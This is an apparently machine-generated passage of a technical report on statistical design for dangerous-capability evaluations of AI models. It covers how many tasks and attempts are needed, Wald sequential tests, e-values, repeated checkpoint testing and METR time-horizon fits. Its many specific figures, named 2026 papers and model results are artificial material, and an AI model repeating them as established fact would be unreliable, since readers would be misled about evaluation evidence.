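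The AI Security Institute observed success rates of 30% and 60% for its two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones, with ten attempts each. If these were the true rates, Fisher's test would have found a significant difference only about 12% of the time. The p-value of 0.37 was therefore unsurprising even if the newer checkpoint was twice as likely to succeed.

For a claim about a single range, all 42 attempts can be made on that range, because each one is independent evidence about it. For a claim about a whole class of tasks, the evaluator would need 42 tasks per model if the two models attempted separate sets, and usually fewer if they attempted the same ones.

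### From independent results to tasks and attempts

To turn N independent results into tasks, the evaluator rearranges the formula for effective sample size. With n attempts at each task:

number of tasks = N × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The crossing claim needs 20 independent results. If ρ is 0.67, as estimated in the GPT-5 example, and the model attempts each task six times, the evaluator needs about 15 tasks (20 × (0.67 + 0.055) = 14.5).

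| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 17 | 34 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 15 | 90 |
| Unlimited | 14 | n/a |

Seventy extra attempts save five tasks. Whether that is a good trade depends on the prices.

The conversion is approximate. It matches the variance of the average, but the cut-off comes from a binomial distribution, which the average of 90 correlated attempts does not follow exactly. The larger problem is that the evaluator has to guess ρ or borrow it from another model. Of the measured values given earlier, 0.30 would reduce the requirement to 9 tasks and 0.93 would raise it to 19. Even a proper pilot leaves some error. The errors in Qiu's individual predictions for the ten-template tests ranged from −13% to +16%. An evaluator with a rough idea of how success probabilities vary can check a design by simulating it a few thousand times.

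Attempting each of twenty tasks once avoids the problem. If the evaluator draws the tasks independently from the class, the twenty results are independent whatever ρ is, and the binomial error rates are exact. The same holds for ceiling claims, so the evaluator can read the first column of numbers in the zero-success table as numbers of tasks.

Tasks from the same family still provide less information than randomly chosen ones. Qiu found that 40 coding tasks from only two software repositories had 1.25 times the spread of 40 randomly chosen tasks, so they were as informative as about 26 randomly chosen tasks.

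### A replay of finished benchmarks

The formulas assume that the evaluator knows how tasks vary. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) used real results instead. It took public records in which many agents had attempted every task and replayed them as if the evaluator had stopped partway, to test whether a partial run would lead to the same conclusion as the full run about which of two agents was better.

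For most of the benchmarks, Huang put the tasks in 500 different orders for each pair of agents. At each stopping point, a decision rule resampled the tasks seen so far. It declared a result only if at least 95% of the resamples agreed and the tasks included every group in the benchmark, such as each software repository, in rough proportion to its size. Otherwise the comparison stayed unresolved. A partial run counted as sufficient if no more than 5% of its conclusions in either direction were wrong, no more than 5% came before the tasks covered every group, and no more than 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved.

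| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed, any lead | Share needed, lead over 5 points | Share needed, lead over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (coding) | 300 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

The number of tasks needed to establish any lead ranges from about 70 on tau-bench and 88 on AppWorld to about 450 on SWE-bench Verified. More tasks were usually needed to resolve comparisons rather than to prevent wrong conclusions. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the rule already met the error target, but only because it left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Publishing only the error rate would have made a nearly useless test look excellent.

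The coverage rule seems to account for much of the difference between benchmarks. When Huang let each repository fall one task short of its share, SWE-bench Lite became sufficient at 75%, so the percentages are a poor guide to other tests. The warning about cheap tasks applies better to other tests. Running the cheapest quarter of tau-bench first used only 11.5% of the cost, but it missed required parts of the benchmark every time and gave the wrong result for both comparisons with a lead over 10 points. The cheapest tasks at the hardest level of a capability ladder may likewise be the least typical.

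Huang treats the finished benchmark as the truth, so a partial run must match it once every task has been run. This leaves out the uncertainty about tasks that nobody has written yet. By Huang's standard, an evaluator who ran all ten tasks in a ten-task hardest level would have nothing left to learn. The replay therefore understates how many tasks are needed for a claim about the wider class, and its lowest estimate is already about 70. However, it often compares agents with similar scores, and a rise from 20% to 50% is a much larger effect.

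### What the tasks and attempts cost

Attempts are now cheap in many tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) made 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, less than $2 each. Harder tasks cost more. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security company Irregular, which ran its own tasks for the same study, paid close to $100 an attempt for a few of its harder ones. The software around the model can affect the cost as much as the task does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, on the same model, the same job cost $0.08 a run with one coding agent and $1.86 with another, largely because of how much text the provider could reuse from its cache.

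A test may also be cheap because its token budget is too small. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The institute warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A claim that the model succeeds at most 20% of the time could then hold at the smaller budget but not at the larger one.

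Building hard tasks costs far more than running them. METR has offered outside contributors a base price of three times what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. At $100 an hour, that is $3,000 for a ten-hour task and $38,400 for a 128-hour one. Four timed human attempts add $4,000 and $51,200, bringing the totals to $7,000 and $89,600 respectively.

These figures are enough to estimate the cost of testing the ceiling claim at 20% and the crossing claim of 20% against 50%. The table assumes that an attempt costs $60 for a ten-hour task, the institute's maximum, and $25,600 for a 128-hour task, the full budget under METR's protocol.

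| Design | Ten-hour tasks | 128-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling claim, 14 tasks, 1 attempt each | $99,000 | $1.6 million |
| Crossing claim, 20 tasks, 1 attempt each | $141,000 | $2.3 million |
| Crossing claim, 15 tasks, 6 attempts each | $110,000 | $3.6 million |

For ten-hour tasks, repeating attempts is the cheaper way to reach 20 independent results. For 128-hour tasks at full budget, repeating attempts costs $1.3 million more than building five extra tasks. The two designs cost the same when an attempt at a 128-hour task costs $6,400. Real attempts may well cost less than that, since METR's figure is an allowance and models rarely need all of it.

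Testing a single crossing claim about month-long tasks could therefore use up most of the few million dollars that METR wanted its whole protocol to cost. Reusing the tasks for later models spreads the building cost, as long as the tasks don't leak. Testing costs much less when the task already exists. The 84 attempts needed to compare two models on one cyber range would cost about $5,000 at $60 each.

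Running attempts takes time as well as money. METR says that about 1,000 attempts should take a day in theory but take at least one to two weeks in practice, because systems break, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious successes.

### When the number is out of reach

Five tasks are too few for any of these designs, so the simplest option for an evaluator with only five is to make a weaker claim. If the model fails all five, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success probability is below 45%, or with 80% confidence that it is below 28%. The evaluator can also limit the claim to these five tasks, which requires more attempts at them but no new tasks. Either approach is honest if the evaluator states the bound and the confidence level, and a developer can then judge whether the evidence is enough for the decision.

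Fewer tasks are also needed if the test only has to detect a larger rise in success rate. With seven tasks and an alarm at four successes, the test has 87% power to detect a model with a true success rate of 70%, and a 3% chance of a false alarm for a model at 20%. It would miss a model at 50% half the time. This design suits an evaluator who tests often and expects capabilities to jump, but is a poor fit for one who has a single chance to test before release.

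A third possibility is to tolerate more false alarms. With five tasks and an alarm at two successes, a model with a 50% success rate sets off the alarm 81% of the time, compared with 19% when false alarms are limited to 5%. A model with a 20% success rate sets it off 26% of the time. If an alarm leads to a closer look rather than straight to expensive safeguards, this lower threshold is probably the best use of five tasks.

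Raising the threshold itself is riskier. Going from 10% to 30% reduces the number of tasks needed from 29 to 9, but this helps only if a model with a 25% success probability would be acceptable. If the threshold was set at 10% because of what an attacker could do with ten tries, a limited budget doesn't justify raising it.

For some dangers, no test of this kind will be large enough. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean results would barely distinguish a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000 from half that rate, and argues that evaluators should then stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur also suggests a less demanding alternative, which is to find a test that separates the hypotheses more sharply. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from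 a benchmark where the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. For capability tests, the equivalent is a task that a model above the threshold nearly always solves and a model below it almost never does. Such a task would provide as much evidence as several ordinary ones, but an evaluator would need models on both sides of the threshold to show that it works, and at the hardest level there may not yet be a model above the threshold.

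How the model failed can also be evidence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise with 156 tasks for each combination of model and language, where a difference of 2% is about three tasks. The testers prioritised patterns of behaviour over exact pass rates. The records of five failed attempts can show whether the model went wrong at the start or stopped one step short of finishing, which can't be learned from a count of zero successes. These records can't provide a success probability, so they don't replace the missing tasks in a crossing or ceiling claim.

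Tasks at easier levels can also help, and they compete for the same money. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator who estimates a system's danger by the highest level at which any test detects it. In their model, the chance of missing that a system has crossed a danger threshold is e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. That chance is 37% if S is 1 and 14% if S is 2. They find that evaluators should split new investment between the most severe levels and levels just above what current systems can do, because spending everything on the top would leave a range of levels where systems could advance unnoticed. The model is purely theoretical, and they accept that the sensitivity of real tests is difficult to measure, but it gives a reason not to spend the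 whole budget on five more month-long tasks.

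## Stopping a test early without inflating its errors

Attempts at month-long tasks can be so expensive that an evaluator has good reason to check the results as they arrive and stop once they look decisive. But ordinary confidence intervals and fixed sample sizes assume that the evaluator chose the number of attempts beforehand, and their stated error rates are wrong if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. A sequential test solves this with a stopping rule that is fixed in advance and accounts for the repeated checks.

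### How checking every result distorts a test

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the evaluator runs it until the first success, up to a limit of 20 attempts. The test will produce a success 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), and a success proves that the model can do the task. But if the evaluator reports successes divided by attempts, the rate will average about 25% rather than 10%, even counting tests with no success as zero. The average is too high because a model that succeeds on its second attempt, for example, scores 50%, and the test stops before further failures can lower that score.

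Even an evaluator who calculates a confidence bound can raise too many false alarms by checking it after every attempt. Suppose the threshold for a crossing claim is 20%, and the model's success probability is exactly 20%. An evaluator who calculates the exact one-sided 95% lower bound once, after 20 attempts, will wrongly claim a crossing 3% of the time. If the evaluator calculates it after every attempt and stops as soon as it is above 20%, the false alarm rate over those 20 attempts rises to 11%. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to push the bound above 20%, and stopping there prevents later failures from bringing it back down. With no limit on attempts, a false alarm is eventually certain.

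### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The classic remedy comes from factory quality control. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that compares two possible success probabilities, p₀ and p₁, after every result. The evaluator keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does, and stops when the total reaches either of two limits. For 10% against 50%, with both error rates set at 5%:

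- a success adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609
- a failure subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588
- the test stops for "crossed" at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944
- the test stops for "not crossed" at −2.944

After two straight successes, the total is 3.219 and the test stops with the conclusion "crossed". Five straight failures bring the total to −2.939, about 0.005 short of the limit. A sixth brings it to −3.527, and the test stops with the conclusion "not crossed".

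A mixed sequence takes longer. If the model fails twice, succeeds, fails, and then succeeds twice, the total goes −0.588, −1.176, 0.434, −0.154, 1.455, 3.065, and the test stops for "crossed" after six attempts. The evaluator can work out the stopping points beforehand and then only has to count:

| Successes so far | Stop for "crossed" if failures are | Stop for "not crossed" if failures reach |
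|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 6 |
| 1 | n/a | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 or fewer | 14 |
| 4 | 5 or fewer | 16 |

A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 13 attempts, with an alarm at four successes. Wald's test usually needs fewer:

| True success probability | Chance of the verdict "crossed" | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 23% | 12 |
| 25% | 41% | 12 |
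| 50% | 97% | 7 |

*AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to repeated runs of AI agents to detect whether they have got worse, cites the classical proof that no test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average. The proof applies only if the true rate is one of the two chosen values. If the true rate is between them, the test takes longer because the results don't consistently favour either value. At a true rate of 25%, the test is still undecided after 20 attempts 14% of the time, and its eventual conclusion is nearly equally likely to go either way. The error limits don't cover models with rates between the two values, so an evaluator who would regard a false alarm at 20% as a serious error has to set p₀ at 20%.

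Stopping early also makes the estimate of a model's success rate less precise. On the Zero Energy cyber range, Wald's test would have stopped after GPT-6.2 Astra's first two successes. Two successes in two attempts give a lower bound of only 16% on the model's success rate, compared with 74% from all twelve attempts.

With five tasks and one attempt at each, the 10%-against-50% test cannot return "not crossed", because that verdict requires at least six failures. A model with a 50% success rate would get the verdict "crossed" 53% of the time, and otherwise the test would end without a verdict. With ten tasks, the test reaches a verdict about 82% of the time, whether the true rate is 10% or 50%.

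The 20%-against-50% test is even harder to finish. A "not crossed" result takes at least seven tasks, and a "crossed" result within five tasks requires four successes. A model with a 50% success rate has a 19% chance of reaching that, the same as in the fixed test with five tasks. Stopping early may save an attempt, but it can't increase the power of five tasks. An evaluator who runs out of tasks should report that the test was undecided, or use a final cut-off chosen before the test.

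### One planned look in the middle

Checking after every result is often impractical for long tasks. An evaluator who waits for one 100-hour run to finish before launching the next could spend months on a test. A two-stage design lets the evaluator run a batch at once, then run another only if the results are unclear. Dodge and Romig worked out such schemes for factory inspection in 1929, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*.

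One workable design for distinguishing a true success rate of 10% from one of 50% starts with six tasks. The evaluator concludes "not crossed" if there are no successes and "crossed" if there are three or more. With one or two successes, the evaluator runs eight more tasks and concludes "crossed" if there are at least four successes across all fourteen, and "not crossed" otherwise. The false alarm rate at 10% is 4.8%, and the missed crossing rate at 50% is 3.7%. The test uses an average of 9.6 tasks at a true rate of 10% and 8.6 at 50%.

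The evaluator also needs to build the last eight tasks only if the first six don't decide the result. At $89,600 for each 128-hour task, those eight would cost about $717,000. The design would save that money 55% of the time for a model with a 10% success rate and 67% of the time for a model with a 50% success rate. However, the later tasks must come from the same class as the first six. If the team builds them after seeing which tasks the model solved, it may unintentionally make them easier or harder, so it should at least write the specifications before seeing those results.

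A planned second look can also allow a ceiling claim after one success. For a 20% ceiling, extending the 14-task plan to 22 tasks after one success would raise the error rate to 7%. The evaluator can instead start with 17 tasks and make the claim if the model fails them all. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator runs six more tasks and makes the claim if it fails all six. This plan's error rate is 4.8% for a model whose true success rate is exactly 20%. It uses 17 tasks if it ends at the first stage and 23 if it continues, compared with 14 and 22 for the single-look plans.

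### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

Sometimes an evaluator can't say in advance when a test will stop, for example because the budget might run out or the release date might move. Methods based on e-values allow for this. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. An e-process is a sequence of numbers, updated after each result, whose latest value is an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the rule for using one, which is to reject the hypothesis once the e-process reaches 1/α. The chance of a false rejection is then at most α, however often the evaluator checks the results.

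*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of changes in statistical practice, explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the success rate is 10%, and the gambler starts with $1. A bet designed for a rate of 50% multiplies the money by 5 after a success and by 5/9 after a failure. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most one in twenty, so rejecting the hypothesis when the money reaches $20 keeps the error rate at or below 5%. After three successes and three failures, the gambler has $21.43, enough to reject the 10% hypothesis.

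*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this is Wald's test with no lower limit. Without that limit, the evaluator can abandon the test at any time, for any reason, and the false alarm guarantee still holds.

A confidence sequence turns the same idea into an interval. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible success rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not reached $20. All the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate together with 95% probability, so the evaluator can stop at any of them. The price is width. In this comparison, the bets are spread evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 1:

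| Result | Exact interval, number of attempts fixed | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0–52% | 0–62% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–42% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 4–73% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 19–92% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 63–100% |

Six completions in ten attempts are no longer enough to claim a success rate above 20% if the evaluator was free to stop at any time. When only ten attempts are feasible, it is usually better to fix that number in advance and keep the narrower confidence interval.

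Some evaluators use Bayesian methods to avoid this penalty. The updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping does not affect it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses this argument to justify optstop, a tool from the AI Security Institute that stops testing once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. The argument is sound, but the false alarm rate for a model just below the threshold can still rise with every look. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that a similar claim, that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules, holds only under specific conditions. In Pilditch's simulation, nominal 94% Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about 80% of the time. Pilditch accepts this shortfall and guarantees only a narrow interval, which is not enough to support a crossing or ceiling claim.

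### Savings on benchmarks with many questions

In Pilditch's trials, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and barely changed the scores. Each trial had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and the target was an interval less than 5 percentage points wide. Pilditch warns that smaller tests leave less room for savings, and a test with five tasks and ten attempts at each may leave none. Even if all 50 attempts failed and the evaluator treated them as independent, a uniform prior would give a 97% interval 6.6 points wide, still above the target. As a safeguard for rare successes, optstop also multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%. This is a sensible precaution for dangerous capabilities, but it makes early stopping even less likely.

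*CELEUS* (2026) uses an e-process to estimate a model's score from part of a large pool of questions. A smaller model predicts the result on every question, and the method then checks the questions where the prediction seems least certain and corrects for this uneven selection. It needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a standard e-process to reach an interval 5 points wide. In a simulated test with a target error rate of 5%, its intervals missed the true score 2% of the time, while those from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16% of the time.

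CELEUS achieved these savings on pools of 68,221 to 127,600 questions, and it still had to check more than 3,000 of them. It also widens the interval by √(ln(2/α₂)/2N) on each side to cover new questions of the same kind, where N is the size of the pool and α₂ is 0.025. This adds about half a percentage point for the pools in the experiments, but 47 points for ten tasks and 66 for five. With so few tasks, the interval would be nearly useless even after the evaluator had run all of them. CELEUS also needs the tested model's answers to the whole pool before it chooses which ones to check, so it saves only the cost of judging answers. In agent tests, most of the cost is in producing them.

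Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to narrow confidence sequences faster by choosing questions according to how earlier models had done on them. On some simulated benchmarks, several elaborate rules for choosing the next question did no better than picking one at random. Even when the method knew the model's true chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, some runs used all 500 without reaching the target width. At the hardest level, earlier models may have failed every task, so their records would help little in choosing, and with five tasks the evaluator will probably need to run them all anyway. Random order is therefore a good default for a small test.

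### Ending a run before it finishes

An evaluator can also save money within a run by ending it once the outcome seems clear. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on the records of earlier agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the run ends and that classifier's prediction counts as the result. In one 45-step coding run, for example, the agent fixed the problem at step 23 with its only change to the source code. Across three benchmarks, stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the steps, with 89% to 97% of the predictions correct, and shifted agents' scores by one or two points on average.

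An error of one or two points matters more at the hardest level. On Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, the failure classifier ended about 28% of runs and was wrong about 3.4% of those, so nearly 1% of all runs were successes recorded as failures. At that rate, a model with a 5% success rate would have almost a fifth of its successes recorded as failures. The success classifier ended no Toolathlon runs at the recommended setting.

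The method also needs completed runs on the same benchmark. If every earlier model failed the hardest tasks, the classifiers would have no examples of success on them and might well stop the first run that was going to succeed. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, but advise running agents to completion for published scores. Tests used to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability should be at least as strict as those for published scores.

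Early behaviour may also reveal little about whether a run will succeed. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs of coding agents and tested whether the first 20,000 tokens could distinguish successful from failed runs at the same task. Their predictors did no better than chance. But knowing how often other runs had solved a task was enough to rank runs from different tasks almost perfectly. EarlyEval can wait much longer than 20,000 tokens before it decides, so the two results don't conflict, but some of its accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks. That helps little when every task is hard and the question is whether this model can now solve one.

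Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether it helps to abandon an unpromising run and start again. With a total limit of 75,000 tokens per task, restarting runs with below-average prospects, rather than letting them continue, lowered the success rate in all four combinations of model and software, in one case from 29% to 21%.

### Stopping on one task settles only that task

Wald's error rates assume that each result is an independent draw from whatever the claim is about. If the evaluator makes every attempt at one task, the result applies only to that task. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a class and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 50%, but an evaluator who picks one task at random and applies the 10%-against-50% test to it will see six straight failures half the time. The missed crossing rate is then 50%, ten times the intended limit. False alarms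 also rise, because a model that always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the rest will get two straight successes, and therefore the verdict "crossed", 10% of the time.

If the claim is about the whole class of tasks, each step in the sequential test should use a new task drawn at random. If the evaluator wants several attempts at each task, it is simplest to combine them into one result, such as "solved at least once in three attempts", and to set p₀ and p₁ for pass@3 instead of for the probability of success on a single attempt.

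*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves. The method compares each new version with the current one on a fixed set of tasks, taken in random order, and counts each program's result on each task only once. In six recorded series of rewrites, it reached every decision using 19% of the results on average, with no wrong decisions. The paper's claims cover only the recorded results on those tasks, and each series used far more than five or ten tasks.

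Running tasks in parallel can also spoil the random order. Quick successes arrive first, while an agent that is stuck may work until its budget runs out. An evaluator who looks at whatever has finished could see mostly successes and stop too soon. Evaluators should analyze results in the order they drew the tasks, even if that means waiting for a slow run.

### Testing one checkpoint after another

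Developers often test several checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model as training continues, and each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10). If the checkpoints face the same tasks, their results are correlated and the figure will usually be lower, but it can still be far above 5%. The same problem is more dangerous for ceiling claims. A developer who kept retesting a model whose ability was exactly at the threshold, with fresh tasks each time, would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

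Wang and colleagues control the total by giving each round its own error limit, with the limits adding up to no more than 5%. This works whether or not the tests are independent. For ten checkpoints, each could have a limit of 0.5%. If the number of checkpoints is unknown, the limits could halve each time (2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on), though later tests would soon have almost no power. The developer could also assign most of the 5% to the checkpoints that matter most, such as the one it plans to release, provided it decides this before seeing any results.

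A stricter limit on false positives greatly reduces the power of a small test. With 20 tasks and a threshold success rate of 20%, lowering the limit from 5% to 0.5% raises the cut-off from eight successes to ten and reduces the power to detect a model with a true success rate of 50% from 87% to 59%. At the stricter limit, 30 tasks are needed to bring power back up to 82%.

A confirmation test is probably a better choice. The evaluator keeps the alarm at eight successes in 20 tasks for every checkpoint. After an alarm, the evaluator runs 20 fresh tasks and confirms the crossing if the model solves at least seven. For a checkpoint with a true success rate of exactly 20%, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is 0.3%, or about 3% over ten such checkpoints. The power at 50% is 82%, the same as running 30 tasks at every checkpoint, and most checkpoints below the threshold don't need the extra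 tasks. The developer should still take precautions while waiting for the confirmation result, since a model that sets off the first alarm may have crossed the threshold.

An evaluator could also carry one e-process through the whole series, testing the hypothesis that no checkpoint so far has crossed the threshold. But the early, weaker checkpoints would lose most of the gambler's money. In the 10%-against-50% example, six failures reduce $1 to 3 cents, and a later checkpoint would then need five straight successes instead of two to reach $20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a related tool, the e-detector, designed to detect changes in a stream of results. It suits a model whose capability may jump partway through training, but detecting a change still takes several results, and each checkpoint provides only five.

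## Using results on easier tasks to estimate the hardest level

A model that has attempted five tasks at the hardest level has usually attempted many more at easier levels. If its success rate falls steadily as tasks get harder, an evaluator can fit a curve to the results from all levels and use it to estimate the success rate at the hardest one. METR's time horizons are the best-known use of this method, and their recent history is a good guide to how far a curve can make up for missing tasks.

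### One curve for the whole ladder

METR assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on how long the task takes a person. The logistic curve in METR's March 2026 account of the method is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling t divides the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 2^β.

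The fitting software looks for the h and β that maximise a weighted log-likelihood, summed over all the tasks:

Σ w × [S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

S is the model's observed success rate on a task, so a task counts the same after sixty attempts as after six. The weight w is the family weight described earlier, one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Families have up to 20 tasks. METR can then use h and β to calculate the task length for any other success rate q as h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β).

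An example shows how much strength the curve lends to a thin top level. Take the seven levels of METR's protocol, with 20 tasks on each of levels 0 to 5, five tasks on level 6, and one attempt at each task. Suppose the model's true success probability is 50% on level 4 and 16% on level 6, and the curve fits every level exactly, with a β of 0.6. The standard theory of logistic regression then gives these standard errors for the success probability on level 6:

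| Results used | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The five level 6 tasks alone | 16.4 |
| All 125 tasks, with the curve | 6.3 |
| The 120 easier tasks alone, with the curve | 6.9 |

Fitting one curve to all levels makes the estimate for level 6 as precise as one from 33 level 6 tasks. But dropping the five hardest tasks barely changes the standard error, so nearly all of that precision comes from the easier tasks. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that one curve fits every level.

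### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR calculates its intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with replacement, then tasks within each of those families, then attempts within each of those tasks. It recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the new h. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval.

Each family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the interval reflects how much the estimate depends on any one family. The interval therefore suits claims about a wider class of tasks. METR describes it as covering what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, so it is too wide for judging only whether a second run on the same tasks would give a similar result.

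The bootstrap leaves out two other sources of error. Every resample uses the same type of curve and treats each task's human time as exact, even though many of those times are estimates.

### The intervals as models reached the top of the suite

The bootstrap worked fairly well while models' horizons were in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. METR says the error bars were historically about a factor of two in each direction. They grew much wider as models approached the longest tasks.

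| Model | Suite | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 228 tasks | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 228 tasks | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 228 tasks | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 tasks | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 tasks | 5.3 | 2.8–12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks | about 12 | 5.3–66 | 12.5 |

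On the old suite, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The new suite had about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and the estimate became 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. But the gain in precision lasted only one generation of models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra gives it an interval proportionally as wide as Opus 4.5's on the old suite.

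The interval looks less alarming when converted to success probabilities. METR's figures put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes and its 50% horizon at 12 hours, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. Success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 56% on an 8-hour task to 37% on a 30-hour one. Horizons of 5.3 and 66 hours then correspond to success rates of 34% and 70% on a 16-hour task. That range is about as wide as the Wilson interval for 15 successes in 30 independent attempts, which is respectable precision for a hard level.

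Because the curve is shallow, a small change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 had done ten percentage points better on 12-hour tasks, with the same slope, its horizon would have been nearly 24 hours. An evaluator deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold should therefore use the success probability at the hardest level's typical task length instead of the horizon. Calculating that probability from each resampled curve gives the values needed for the interval.

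METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, the same day it posted the warning about measurements above 16 hours. A measurement above 16 hours shows little more than that the suite is too easy to measure the model well.

These estimates are now out of date. Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their November 2026 update that the capabilities they measure "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, while the January suite had no task over 30 hours. "About a working week" is too rough to establish whether a model has crossed any particular level, but it shows how far the hardest level has had to move.

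Faisal also reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a suite's longest tasks are four times the best model's current horizon, the best horizon will reach them in about seven months. Timing people on a single 128-hour task could take METR a large part of that time.

### Five tasks that moved the estimate by five hours

About 15% of the tasks in the January suite are public, so models could have seen them in training. METR therefore recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

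Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks that involve optimising something, such as a program's speed. Opus 4.5 solved one of the five every time, and the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 solved three of those four every time and the other in 86% of its attempts.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR concluded that the high scores seemed legitimate and showed how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon.

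If that is right, the two figures estimate the horizon for different classes of task, one with more optimisation work than the other, and neither is wrong. An evaluator who had never built RE-Bench would have reported about seven hours in good faith. On a 16-hour task, the two curves give success probabilities of about 46% and 37%, so both could lead to the same verdict. But if the rule were to raise the alarm at a horizon of ten hours, one figure would trigger it and the other would not.

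### How failures on easy tasks distort the top

The logistic curve is sensitive to results far from the hardest level. It gives a capable model a success probability close to 100% on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even trivial tasks. A failure where the curve gives 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by ln(1000), or 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it gives 50%. The fitting software reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which raises the estimated success rate on the longest tasks.

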